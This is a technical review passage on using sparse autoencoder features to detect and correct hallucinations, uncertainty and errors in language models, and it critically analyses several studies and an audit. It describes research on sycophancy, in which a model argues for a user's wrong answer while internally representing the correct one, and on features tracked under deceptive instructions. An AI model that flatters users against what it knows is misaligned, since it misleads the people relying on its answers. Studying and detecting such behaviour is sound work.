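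Researchers can easily search feature labels for "uncertainty", but they need to check the results. A label describes the text that activates a feature, so a feature labelled "uncertainty" may respond to articles about uncertain events, whether or not the model is unsure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores do not distinguish a trained network from a random one, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Researchers can also choose features by measuring their effect on the output.

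The simplest method that uses labels compares how often a feature fires on two classes of examples. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call the difference between the two frequencies a separation score. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, compare average activations instead. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements either honestly or deceptively, and picked the features whose average activation changed most between the two instructions. One feature in the 16th layer of the Llama model was active almost only under the honest instruction. Long and colleagues didn't test the effect of editing these features. Because they compared two instructions, the features may track whether the prompt asks for a lie, regardless of whether the statement is true.

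Comparing average activations is closely related to computing a mean difference. Because the decoder is linear, we can write the mean difference as

μ₊ − μ₋ = Σ (f̄_j⁺ − f̄_j⁻) d_j + e

where f̄_j⁺ and f̄_j⁻ are the average activations of feature j on the two classes, and e is the difference between the average reconstruction errors. All the decoder directions have length one, so the feature whose average changes most is simply the largest term in this sum. Steering with it keeps one term of the mean difference and drops the others. This helps if the dropped terms are confounds, such as answer length, and hurts if they carry part of the truth signal. It also doesn't guarantee that the largest term isn't itself a confound.

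Researchers can also compute the AUROC of every feature on labelled answers and pick the feature with the highest. If they record only whether a feature fires, not how strongly, this gives the same ranking as the separation score, because a feature with a separation of s has an AUROC of 0.5 + s/2. A feature that fires on 30% of wrong answers and on no right ones therefore reaches only 0.65, even though the answer is wrong every time it fires. Ranking by AUROC favours features that fire often, and may miss a precise one that covers a single kind of error.

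Choosing the best of many features also inflates the score. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, a feature unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If a dictionary held 16,384 such features, all independent and active to different degrees on every example, the best would reach about 0.73 by chance. Real features are zero on most examples, which reduces the spread, but the best feature's score still means little until researchers check it on answers they didn't use to choose it.

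In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) use a related measure, mutual information, which is how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Here the label is whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied with the question. After selecting the features, they had GPT-5 describe them from examples. GPT-5 described one of the most predictive features in Llama 3.1 8B as "unsupported numeric/time specifics", and this feature fired when an answer gave an age that the source didn't mention.

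The choice of labelled data had a large effect on what this method found. With features from Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on RAGTruth, a dataset that covers several tasks, had an AUROC of 0.88 on that dataset. A detector trained on another dataset, AggreFact, scored 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing. Xiong and colleagues' detectors also worked better with the encoder's values from before the activation function than with those from after it, with accuracies of 69% and 56% respectively on one dataset. So some of the useful signal was in values that the activation function removes, where the feature counts as inactive.

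### Combining features in a classifier

The methods so far score one feature at a time. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, trained a classifier on all of them together. They gave three small models factual questions with a proposed answer, right or wrong, and asked whether the claim was correct. They encoded the activation at the end of each prompt and fitted a logistic regression to the standardised feature activations, adding this penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

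c Σ |w_j|

The penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of features. When two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, so a weight of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. The weights are still a filter, so a feature may have a large weight only because it cancels noise in another feature.

Shiromani and colleagues used the resulting truth direction to detect sycophancy. In their test, a user insisted on the wrong answer, and the model wrote a short explanation followed by a verdict on whether the user was right. The "hypocrisy gap" is the model's truth score on the neutral question minus its average truth score over the explanation. A large gap is meant to show that the model represents the correct answer internally but argues against it. The gap predicted whether the model would agree with the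 user with an AUROC of 0.73 for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B. A baseline using the probabilities of the two verdicts scored 0.42, 0.50 and 0.45.

These results are weaker than they look, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55, and the comparison then does as well as the gap on Qwen. The truth score of the explanation alone had an AUROC of 0.24 for Gemma and 0.36 for Llama, which become 0.76 and 0.64 when reversed, both better than the gap. In these two models, the signal came from the explanation the model had already written, and including the measure of the model's prior knowledge made the prediction worse. Shiromani and colleagues also warn that a classifier trained on one prompt template may have learned something about the template instead of a general notion of truth.

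### Attribution to the answer

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, choose features by how they would push the output. For each feature, they compute

C_j = f_j d_j · (u_wrong − u_correct)

where u_wrong and u_correct are the output vectors of the wrong and the correct answer's tokens. This is how much the feature would raise the wrong token's logit relative to the correct one's if its contribution went straight to the output. In fact, the features come from layers 23 to 35 of Gemma 2 9B, numbered from 0 to 41, so between 6 and 18 more layers process the contribution first.

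The method uses labels at every stage. Chen and colleagues first chose the layers by measuring how far hallucinated answers lie from the average factual answer in feature space. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, with about 30 active at a typical token. They ranked the features by the average size of C_j, kept the top 100, and trained a sparse logistic regression on them to detect hallucinations. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out questions from HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.80 on TriviaQA.

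It is less clear how much of this success comes from the selection. Randomly chosen features scored 0.68 on TriviaQA in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.62 in another, both well below 0.80. But when Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to two smaller Gemma 3 models, the selected features scored 0.775 and random ones 0.761. In their study, 95.5% of the features the classifier kept failed a test for artifacts such as answer letter and prompt format.

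Chen and colleagues describe narrow features. One was most active when the model wrongly gave the year 1993, and another when it confused people in the same field, such as Tesla and Edison. A feature that promotes "1993" causes an error only when 1993 is the wrong year, so the sign of its attribution depends on the question. Attribution can explain a particular mistake when the correct answer is already known, but it doesn't by itself yield a direction to subtract for every answer.

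### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues applied the separation score to questions about unfamiliar entities, a common source of hallucinations. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For every feature in every layer, they computed how often it fired on the last token of unknown names minus how often it fired on that of known names, and the reverse. To find general features, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and left out any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for unknown entities fires on Wilson Brown, an invented player, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", while the best one for known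 entities fires on LeBron James.

They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined to answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost every time, while adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly less often. For comparison, they added ten random features from the same layer at the same strength. The edits were large, about twice the norm of the residual stream, and covered the last token of the name and the tokens that end the user's turn. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features seem to change how much later layers attend to the name, and those layers need that attention to retrieve facts about it. The unknown-entity direction also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, and the known-entity direction made it invent facts about Wilson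 Brown, so the edit controls whether the model attempts an answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. They excluded questions the model declined to answer and compared each feature's activation just before right and wrong answers, using a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and on mentions of undisclosed details, which suggests that the model represents its own lack of knowledge similarly to missing information in the news. The steering test on the 100 questions used the entity features, so it isn't evidence that editing this error-predicting feature would prevent errors.

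### Why a truth feature may be missing

A dictionary may contain no single feature for truth, even if the model has a direction for it, possibly because the feature would rarely fire. Suppose a feature would fire on a fraction p of the training tokens, always with strength a, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Adding it to the dictionary lowers the average loss by p(a² − λ). If a is 3 and λ is 1, a feature that fires on one token in 100 lowers the loss by 0.08, and one that fires on one token in a million lowers it by 0.000008. When the dictionary has limited room, training favours the more common feature. Most web text isn't question answering, so moments when a model is about to answer a question wrongly are probably rare in the training data.

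The evidence is mixed on whether training on more relevant text helps. Shiromani and colleagues trained new autoencoders on activations from their sycophancy task, and the hypocrisy gap had an AUROC of only about 0.53 on factual questions. They used just 400 examples and 2,000 training steps, so this isn't a strong test. When they fine-tuned existing autoencoders on the task, the AUROC rose to 0.96 for Gemma 7B and 0.94 for Mistral 7B. However, the fine-tuning used pairs of neutral and pressured prompts for the same question, so the training was no longer unsupervised, and they didn't try to keep the individual features interpretable.

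The sparsity penalty can also break up a general feature, a problem called absorption. Paulo and Belrose give an example in which one feature represents words that start with L and another represents the word "lion". Activating both on the word "lion" incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" feature's decoder direction also includes the part for starting with L, that feature alone is enough and the penalty falls to λ. The general feature then doesn't fire on "lion", even though it should. In the same way, a feature for false statements could stop firing on false statements about capital cities if a more specific feature absorbed them. It would still look like a falsehood feature on most examples, but its gaps would be hard to predict.

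Larger dictionaries can also split one general feature into several specific ones. *HalluSAE* reports separate features for wrong years and confused names. These could have split from a general error feature, but they fit equally well with the model never having had one and making different mistakes for different reasons. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

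Finally, the features in a dictionary depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. The features that fired least often were the least likely to recur, so an error feature that rarely fires may appear in one dictionary and be missing from another.

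Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but its cosine with its counterpart in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A feature for uncertainty could likewise be clear in one dictionary and missing from another. These figures come mostly from autoencoders that were trained on the outputs of feedforward layers and keep a fixed number of features active. Older designs, which penalize the sum of the activations, gave more stable features, so the proportion of shared features may differ for Gemma Scope.

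Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features either. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only slightly worse, but just 2% of the features closely matched those in the larger run, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. According to later work they summarise, unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and fall into small groups that together span much the same space in every run. If so, a second dictionary may still contain the information about error even when none of its features captures it alone.

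A mean difference doesn't vary in this way, since the same model and examples always give the same vector. A researcher can't find a published error feature by its number in a newly trained dictionary, and generally has to repeat the search with labelled examples. The search has succeeded more than once for the entity features, at least. Ferrando and colleagues found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries that a different group had trained.

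## Why a feature that detects errors may not correct them

Researchers usually choose an error feature because its activation, computed by the encoder, is higher on wrong answers than on right ones. They then steer with a different vector, the feature's decoder direction. A feature can therefore detect errors very well even though nobody has tested the effect of moving the model's activations along that direction.

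### Adding, clamping and zeroing

There are three common ways to edit a feature. Addition puts the same amount of the decoder direction, αd_j, into every token's activation.

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value c. The software encodes the activation, replaces the feature's reading f_j with c, and decodes the result. The reconstruction x̂ is imperfect, so passing it on alone would also delete whatever the autoencoder had missed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this by computing the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, before the edit and adding it back afterwards. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the edited feature then cancels:

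x′ = x̂ + (c − f_j)d_j + e = x + (c − f_j)d_j

Zeroing a feature means clamping it to c = 0, which subtracts its whole contribution, f_j d_j. The table shows how much of the decoder direction each edit adds.

| Feature's reading | Add 10 | Clamp to 10 | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | +10 | +7 | −3 |
| 12 | +10 | −2 | −12 |

Clamping a feature to 10 raises it by 7 on a token where its activation is 3 and by 10 on a token where its activation is 0, while adding 10 raises it by 10 on both. Clamping therefore increases the feature most on tokens where it was inactive, and reduces it wherever its activation was above 10.

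Zeroing a feature subtracts its contribution from the model's activations, so it has no effect when the feature is inactive. If an error feature is inactive throughout an answer, zeroing it leaves that answer unchanged, whether the answer is right or wrong. A constant vector, such as a mean difference, changes the activations at every token where it is added, even if the model was not about to make a mistake.

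Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tried setting each feature to its average value. They took the feature's highest activation in each prompt, averaged these, and applied the result to every token in the question or the answer options. The edit was therefore less neutral than it may sound, because it strengthened the feature on every token where it had been inactive.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared addition with clamping on two Gemma 2 models, using a score from 0 to 2 that combines how well the text expresses a concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. Addition averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088. A version of clamping that only raises the feature scored about the same as ordinary clamping, at 0.090. The gap was smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model, where addition scored about 0.17 and clamping 0.12. But Jørgensen and Hansen got much higher scores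 by clamping features they had selected differently, so the choice of feature may matter more than whether it is added or clamped.

### How a good detector can fail as an edit

Suppose a feature is a perfect detector, with an activation of 3 on every wrong answer and 0 on every right one. Its direct effect on the margin is the attribution that *HalluSAE* computes, with the sign reversed. If the feature's decoder direction is perpendicular to the difference between the output vectors of the correct and wrong answers, this effect is zero, and removing the feature has no direct effect on the answer. If their dot product is −0.1, the feature lowers the margin by 0.3. Zeroing the feature would then raise a margin of −2 to −1.7, and the model would still give the wrong answer. Later layers might amplify the change, but the feature's accuracy as a detector doesn't imply that they will.

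Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that a feature that detects errors may not correct them, and they tested this on their own features. They first shortlisted 600 features that predicted errors, confidence or uncertainty and passed their checks for artifacts. Only 77 of these met their criteria for a consistent or large direct effect on the answer's logits, and editing even those rarely corrected a wrong answer.

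A feature may also respond to the cause of an error without contributing to the error. For example, a gap in the model's knowledge may lead it to give a wrong name and also activate an uncertainty feature. Zeroing that feature doesn't fill the gap, and it could make the model more likely to guess.

Some features fire too late to prevent an error. Xiong and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that consistently fired before the model wrote a number or time its source didn't support, and changing the feature's value at those earlier tokens changed what the model wrote. Other features fired only on the unsupported words or after them. These can still flag an answer for a person to check. The distance between the error and the token where the feature fires also varies, so it is hard to know in advance where to edit.

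The opposite failure is also possible. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which studies a toy model whose true features are known, points out that a decoder direction can match a true feature while the encoder never fires when that feature is present. Zeroing the learned feature would then do nothing, though adding its direction might still work. The paper therefore runs two tests on each learned feature, zeroing it on inputs where only the matching true feature is present and forcing it on where the true feature is absent. Both tests measure the change in the intended output. The zeroing test also compares this change with the average change in all the other outputs.

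As with sparse autoencoder features, a probe can detect errors that steering doesn't correct. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They trained probes to detect wrong answers, then steered with the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers, computed in the compressed space that the probe used. They added this difference at one layer, just before the first word of the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

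Roy and colleagues give two possible explanations: the direction may only correlate with errors, or one edit at one position may be the wrong intervention. Their experiment can't distinguish between them. The detectors also performed modestly, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer was a better detector. It is also odd that the edit corrected exactly zero answers even when the models sampled their words at random, because resampling alone should correct a few. An edit too weak to change the text, combined with a fixed random seed, would produce the same result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this edit didn't work, but much weaker evidence that no edit along the same direction could.

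### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish between features that respond to patterns in the input and features that affect the output. They start with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the model's output vectors, skipping any later layers. They then list the 20 tokens the direction favours most and call this list ℓ.

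The input score uses passages that strongly activate the feature. It takes the most active token in each passage and computes the share of those tokens that are in ℓ. A feature scores highly if the words that activate it are also the words its decoder direction favours.

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and the researchers strengthen the feature by ten times the largest feature activation. They then take the highest-ranked token from ℓ and compute

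P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, p is its probability, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, even a token ranked 1,000th loses only 0.4% to the rank term, so the score is nearly the same as the rise in probability. It needs no labelled examples.

One feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at moderate strength has no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in a later layer, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it makes the word "hair" more likely, and at a suitable strength the model continues "She saw" with a description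 of a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. At too high a strength, the model again repeats a single word.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. High input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and these often produced associated words instead of the intended ones. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

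To test whether the output score identifies useful features, they generated 50 short texts with each feature and counted the tokens from ℓ. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text with all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only those whose output score was at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random brought no significant improvement. The test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a feature promotes the tokens being counted.

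AxBench is a more independent test, because a language model judges the text. With the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published for sparse autoencoders. Arad and colleagues' scores were already higher than those before filtering, perhaps because they used a different judge and different instructions.

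The filter also changes which concepts count towards the average. Each concept in this test has one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept, and the remaining concepts may be easier to steer towards. A method that has to handle every concept doesn't have that advantage. At layer 20, a stricter filter also lowered the score, from 0.373 at a threshold of 0.001 to 0.338 at 0.01.

Jørgensen and Hansen found less benefit from the output score. They chose features whose firing matched the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, then required an output score of at least 0.001. Dropping that requirement lowered performance only modestly, and the features they chose still steered better than random ones. This suggests that features that detect topics well can also steer well, although in AxBench, choosing features for better detection did not improve steering.

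Text about baseball tends to continue with more words about baseball, so the same direction can plausibly both detect the topic and steer a model toward it. Wrong answers, however, have no characteristic vocabulary. The output score can identify a feature that promotes "hair", or perhaps "unknown", but no list of 20 tokens contains the right answer to every question. The score is therefore better suited to finding features that make a model express doubt than to finding features that make its answers correct.

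### Predicting steerability from geometry

Computing the output score requires running the model once for each feature. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how easily a feature steers the model from the autoencoder's decoder alone. Their main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 closest decoder directions. They also used its similarity to the closest one. Adding one direction also moves the activation along any directions that overlap with it, so a feature whose neighbours promote the same behaviour should need a smaller push.

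Steerability here is the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Each feature was tested at eight strengths between 0.25 and 20. The features were more active on such prompts than on neutral text and were already known to change the output. The correlations in the table compare features' ranking by neighbour density with their ranking by required strength, leaving out features that never reached the threshold. A negative value means that features in crowded regions tended to need less strength. The AUROC measures how well the geometric predictors identify features that need a strength of 3 or less.

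| Model and layer | Rank correlation | AUROC | Never reached threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | −0.29 | 0.61 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | −0.44 | 0.69 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | −0.51 | 0.74 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −0.55 | 0.82 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | −0.33 | 0.72 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.19 | 0.65 | 0% |

With the larger dictionary, geometry correlated more strongly with the required strength than a trial run at a strength of 1 did (−0.34). Ranking features by geometry takes little compute and can help decide which to try first. Trials are still needed to find the strength each feature requires, because a regression on the geometric measures explained at most 7% of the variance in the logarithm of that strength.

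The prediction also failed in two settings. At layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, close to the output, the correlation was only −0.13 and not statistically significant, and steering often produced nonsense. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was about 0.01 among features that reached the threshold. Including features that never reached it gave a correlation of 0.28, opposite in sign to the prediction, so crowded features were, if anything, harder to steer with.

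All of these tests concern refusal. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that found only 57.5% of actual refusals in a check. A feature with many close neighbours may be easier to steer with, but we can't tell from its neighbours whether it moves the model towards right answers.

### Tuning strength and comparing at equal cost

Researchers can't fairly compare sparse autoencoder features with mean-difference directions by using the same steering strength for both. A decoder direction has length one, while a raw mean difference may be many times longer. Scaling both to length one doesn't solve the problem, because one feature may normally reach a value of 5 and another 80, and the later layers may respond more strongly to one direction than to another. At the same strength, one vector may be near its best setting while the other is too weak to have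 an effect or strong enough to ruin the text.

Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for every method and every concept. They scaled almost all the vectors to length one, multiplied them by the highest activation for the concept, and then tried 14 further multipliers. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the best multiplier and five others to score it. Using separate instructions matters because the best of 14 noisy scores is probably partly luck. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned each feature separately, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions, repeatedly splitting the instructions into one group for choosing the strength and another for scoring it.

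Comparing methods at their best settings can still mislead if those settings have different side effects. In AxBench, raising the steering strength made the model follow instructions less well under every method. In the earlier layers, it also made the concept appear more at first and then less. Because benefits and side effects both change with strength, the useful comparison is between the methods' benefits at the same level of side effects.

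As a hypothetical example, suppose a mean difference corrects 9 of 100 wrong answers and breaks 5 of 100 right ones, while a feature corrects 6 and breaks 1. The mean difference corrects more answers but also breaks more, so to compare them fairly, we would weaken it until it also broke only 1 right answer. It would be the better edit if it still corrected more than 6 wrong ones.

The same question applies to Inference-Time Intervention, where the mean difference steered the model better than the probe direction but also changed its predictions on ordinary web text more. The result doesn't show how the two would compare if both had changed those predictions equally.

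### Random directions as a control

Any large enough edit can change a model's answers, and some of those changes will be corrections. If the margin is −0.05, almost any edit might correct the answer. Researchers therefore need to measure how many answers a meaningless edit of the same size corrects, and subtract that from the number the method corrects.

The simplest control is a random direction of the same length, applied to the same tokens. This control is necessary but easy to outperform. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, so it barely overlaps with most of the directions the model uses. Randomly chosen features from the same autoencoder are a stricter control, because the model's activations vary along their directions.

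Nourbakhsh and colleagues used random features as a control, all active on the test questions. When they edited the question or the answer options, their selected features moved the margin by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.146 for the random ones. The random features had more than three-quarters as much effect, so without the control the 0.187 would have looked like the effect of error features. When they edited the last token of the prompt, the random features moved the margin more than the selected ones did, by 0.237 compared with 0.154.

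The edits made with these random features differed in size from those made with the selected features. After a statistical adjustment for edit size and context, the selected features still had a larger effect on the answer options, by 0.049, but the difference over the question was no longer distinguishable from zero. Part of the selected features' apparent advantage may therefore have come from stronger edits.

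Matching the size of a random control is harder for clamping and zeroing, because the size of those edits varies from token to token. If zeroing a feature subtracts 3 units at one token and nothing at the next, a fair control subtracts 3 units along a random direction at the first token and nothing at the second. A control that added a constant random vector at every token would affect far more of the text, and could make the feature look precise only because it was seldom active.

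## What SAE features do to factual answers

Nourbakhsh and colleagues designed their audit to test whether features that predict wrong answers can also be used to correct them. They gave Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters questions from eight multiple-choice datasets on subjects including common sense, school science, medicine and popular misconceptions. The layout of a question can change a model's answer, so they wrote each question in three formats, reordered the answer options, and asked for the answer in three ways, which gave about 1.5 million prompts. When the models had to reply with only a letter, the smaller one averaged 43.8% correct and the larger one 58.6%.

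### Predicting errors and correcting them

Classifiers that combined up to 1,000 features at the last token of the prompt predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.715 on held-out questions. The AUROC was 0.57 when the researchers read the features over the question, 0.66 over the answer options, and 0.74 over the reasoning that the models wrote when asked for it. It also varied by dataset, from 0.63 on FEVER, where the model judged claims without seeing any evidence, to 0.87 on HaluEval QA, where it had a passage to check. The features predicted how evenly a model spread its probability over the options better than they predicted the correct answer's margin, so they probably partly track uncertainty.

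These classifiers could use any feature, including ones that track the layout of the prompt. Before editing anything, Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored each feature on four possible artifacts: the letter of the correct answer, the prompt format, the order of the options, and the topic or wording of the question. They rejected any feature in the top fifth on any of these scores. Only 2,205 of 81,304 features met this and their other requirements, such as predicting errors on at least two datasets.

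Of the features chosen by the adapted *HalluSAE* method, 95.5% failed the test. The strictness of the test accounts for some of these failures, because a feature fails if it comes in the top fifth on any of four rankings, and 59% of all features would do so if the rankings were independent. The 95.5% rate is still far above 59%, which suggests that the method tends to select features tied to the format or wording of the prompt. A feature can pass the test and still carry a tag for an artifact or a topic, as did 26 of the 55 features that the researchers selected for their main edits.

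They edited these 55 features one at a time, each on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They tested five edits on each prompt: setting the feature to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same edits to random active features and to the adapted HalluSAE features. They also tested 22 features found in the text of the correct option or the strongest wrong one, which requires knowing the answer in advance.

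| Features | Text edited | Edits | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question or options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 |
| Random | Question or options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 |
| Selected | Last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 |
| Random | Last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 |
| Adapted HalluSAE | Last token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 |
| Found using the answer | Correct or strongest wrong option | 14,595 | 6 | 14 |

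Editing the selected features across the question and the options corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers (about one in 530), compared with 0.058% for random features, a statistically significant difference. But the selected-feature edits introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. At the last token, random features corrected more of the wrong answers, 0.347% against 0.159%, though with so few corrections this difference may be due to chance.

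The advantage over random features is also smaller if we count combinations of a feature and a prompt instead of edits. A borderline answer may change under several of the five edits and so count several times. The selected features' 35 corrections came from 14 combinations, while the random features' 8 corrections came from 8. These are roughly 0.38% and 0.29% of the combinations where the answer started out wrong. The selected features were therefore about 1.3 times as likely as random ones to correct a given answer under at least one edit, compared with more than three times if we count each edit separately.

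Some of the selected features push directly towards the correct answer and others towards a wrong one. Setting a feature to zero should help if it favours the wrong answer, and raising it should help if it favours the correct one. The totals pool both kinds of edit across both kinds of feature, so we would expect similar numbers of corrected and broken answers even if every feature had a perfectly consistent effect. The audit therefore doesn't rule out that the right edit for each feature would correct more answers than it breaks.

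Finding the right edit would be difficult, though. A feature's effect often changed direction when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options, and the selected features were not clearly more consistent than random ones. Stronger edits moved the margin further on average, by 0.164 at one standard deviation and 0.268 at four, but the effect grew steadily with strength in only 51.8% of cases.

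The models were also too confident in most of their wrong answers for edits of this size to correct them. In over 90% of their errors, they gave the strongest wrong option a probability of at least 70%. That leaves at most 30% for the correct option, so its margin is −0.85 or lower. The selected features moved the margin by an average of 0.187 over the question and options, less than a quarter of the 0.85 needed to correct even the closest of these errors, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

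Larger edits didn't help. The adapted HalluSAE features moved the margin by an average of 1.76 at the last token, but the net movement was towards the wrong answer. The probability of the correct letter changed by only half a percentage point on average. A shift of 1.76 can change the probability so little only if most of the margins were already large.

The audit covers two small models, four layers and multiple-choice questions. It gives strong evidence that editing one of these features at a time, without knowing which way to push it, doesn't make such models more accurate. It gives less evidence about editing many features at once.

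### Separating uncertainty from incorrectness

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, removed dozens of features together from two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used 14,042 questions from MMLU, half to find and screen the features and half to test the result. Each question has four options, and they measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for them:

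H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option, and highest when it gives each option 25%. They labeled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain", and left out the rest.

Patel and colleagues then made two comparisons for every feature. They looked for uncertainty features by comparing uncertain right answers with confident right answers, and for incorrectness features by comparing confident wrong answers with confident right answers. Some features, which they call confounded, were more active for both the uncertain answers and the wrong ones.

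| Features | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of setting them to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | One feature alone cut accuracy by up to 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | Almost none, with average changes of −0.03 and −0.01 points |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 | A screened group raised accuracy by 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

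The result for uncertainty features shows why removing a feature because of its description can be a mistake. Someone who wanted a more reliable model might well suppress uncertainty, but the worst of these edits reduced Llama's correct answers by a sixth. The feature suppressed in that edit was in the last layer, where it may have helped produce the model's answers, regardless of its link to uncertainty.

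Patel and colleagues conclude from the incorrectness features that a model can track its errors without using that information. A simpler explanation for at least some of these features is that they don't track errors well. Classifiers that used them predicted correctness barely better than chance. When the researchers replaced the strict confidence cut-offs with a split at the median, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that group, although most of the others were reclassified as confounded. They also didn't correct for testing so many features, so some may be in the group by chance.

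The researchers first set each confounded feature to zero on its own and selected those whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. In Llama, 55 of the 102 passed. Removing all 55 together at the last token of the prompt raised accuracy on the test questions from 61.91% to 63.01%, a net gain of about 77 questions out of 7,021. In Gemma, removing 39 features raised accuracy from 67.65% to 67.85%, a gain of about 14 questions, which is small enough to be noise.

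Screening features for their effect on accuracy was essential. When Patel and colleagues kept every feature whose removal lowered entropy, regardless of the effect on accuracy, 86 features passed, and removing them together cut accuracy by 10.8 points. Screening on accuracy alone worked about as well as screening on both, with a gain of 1.18 points. The accuracy screen may also help explain why their result was better than the audit's. The audit chose features by how well they predicted errors and by their direct effect on the logits, and did not screen them by whether editing them improved accuracy.

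### Confidence rose faster than accuracy

Removing the 55 features from Llama cut its average entropy by 75%, from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy rose by 1.1 points. If a model assigns 76% to its top option and divides the rest equally among the other three, its entropy is about 0.81 using natural logarithms, close to the average before the edit. At 96%, the entropy is about 0.21, close to the average afterwards. Average entropy doesn't determine average confidence exactly, but on this rough conversion the model's confidence rose by about 20 points, far more than its accuracy.

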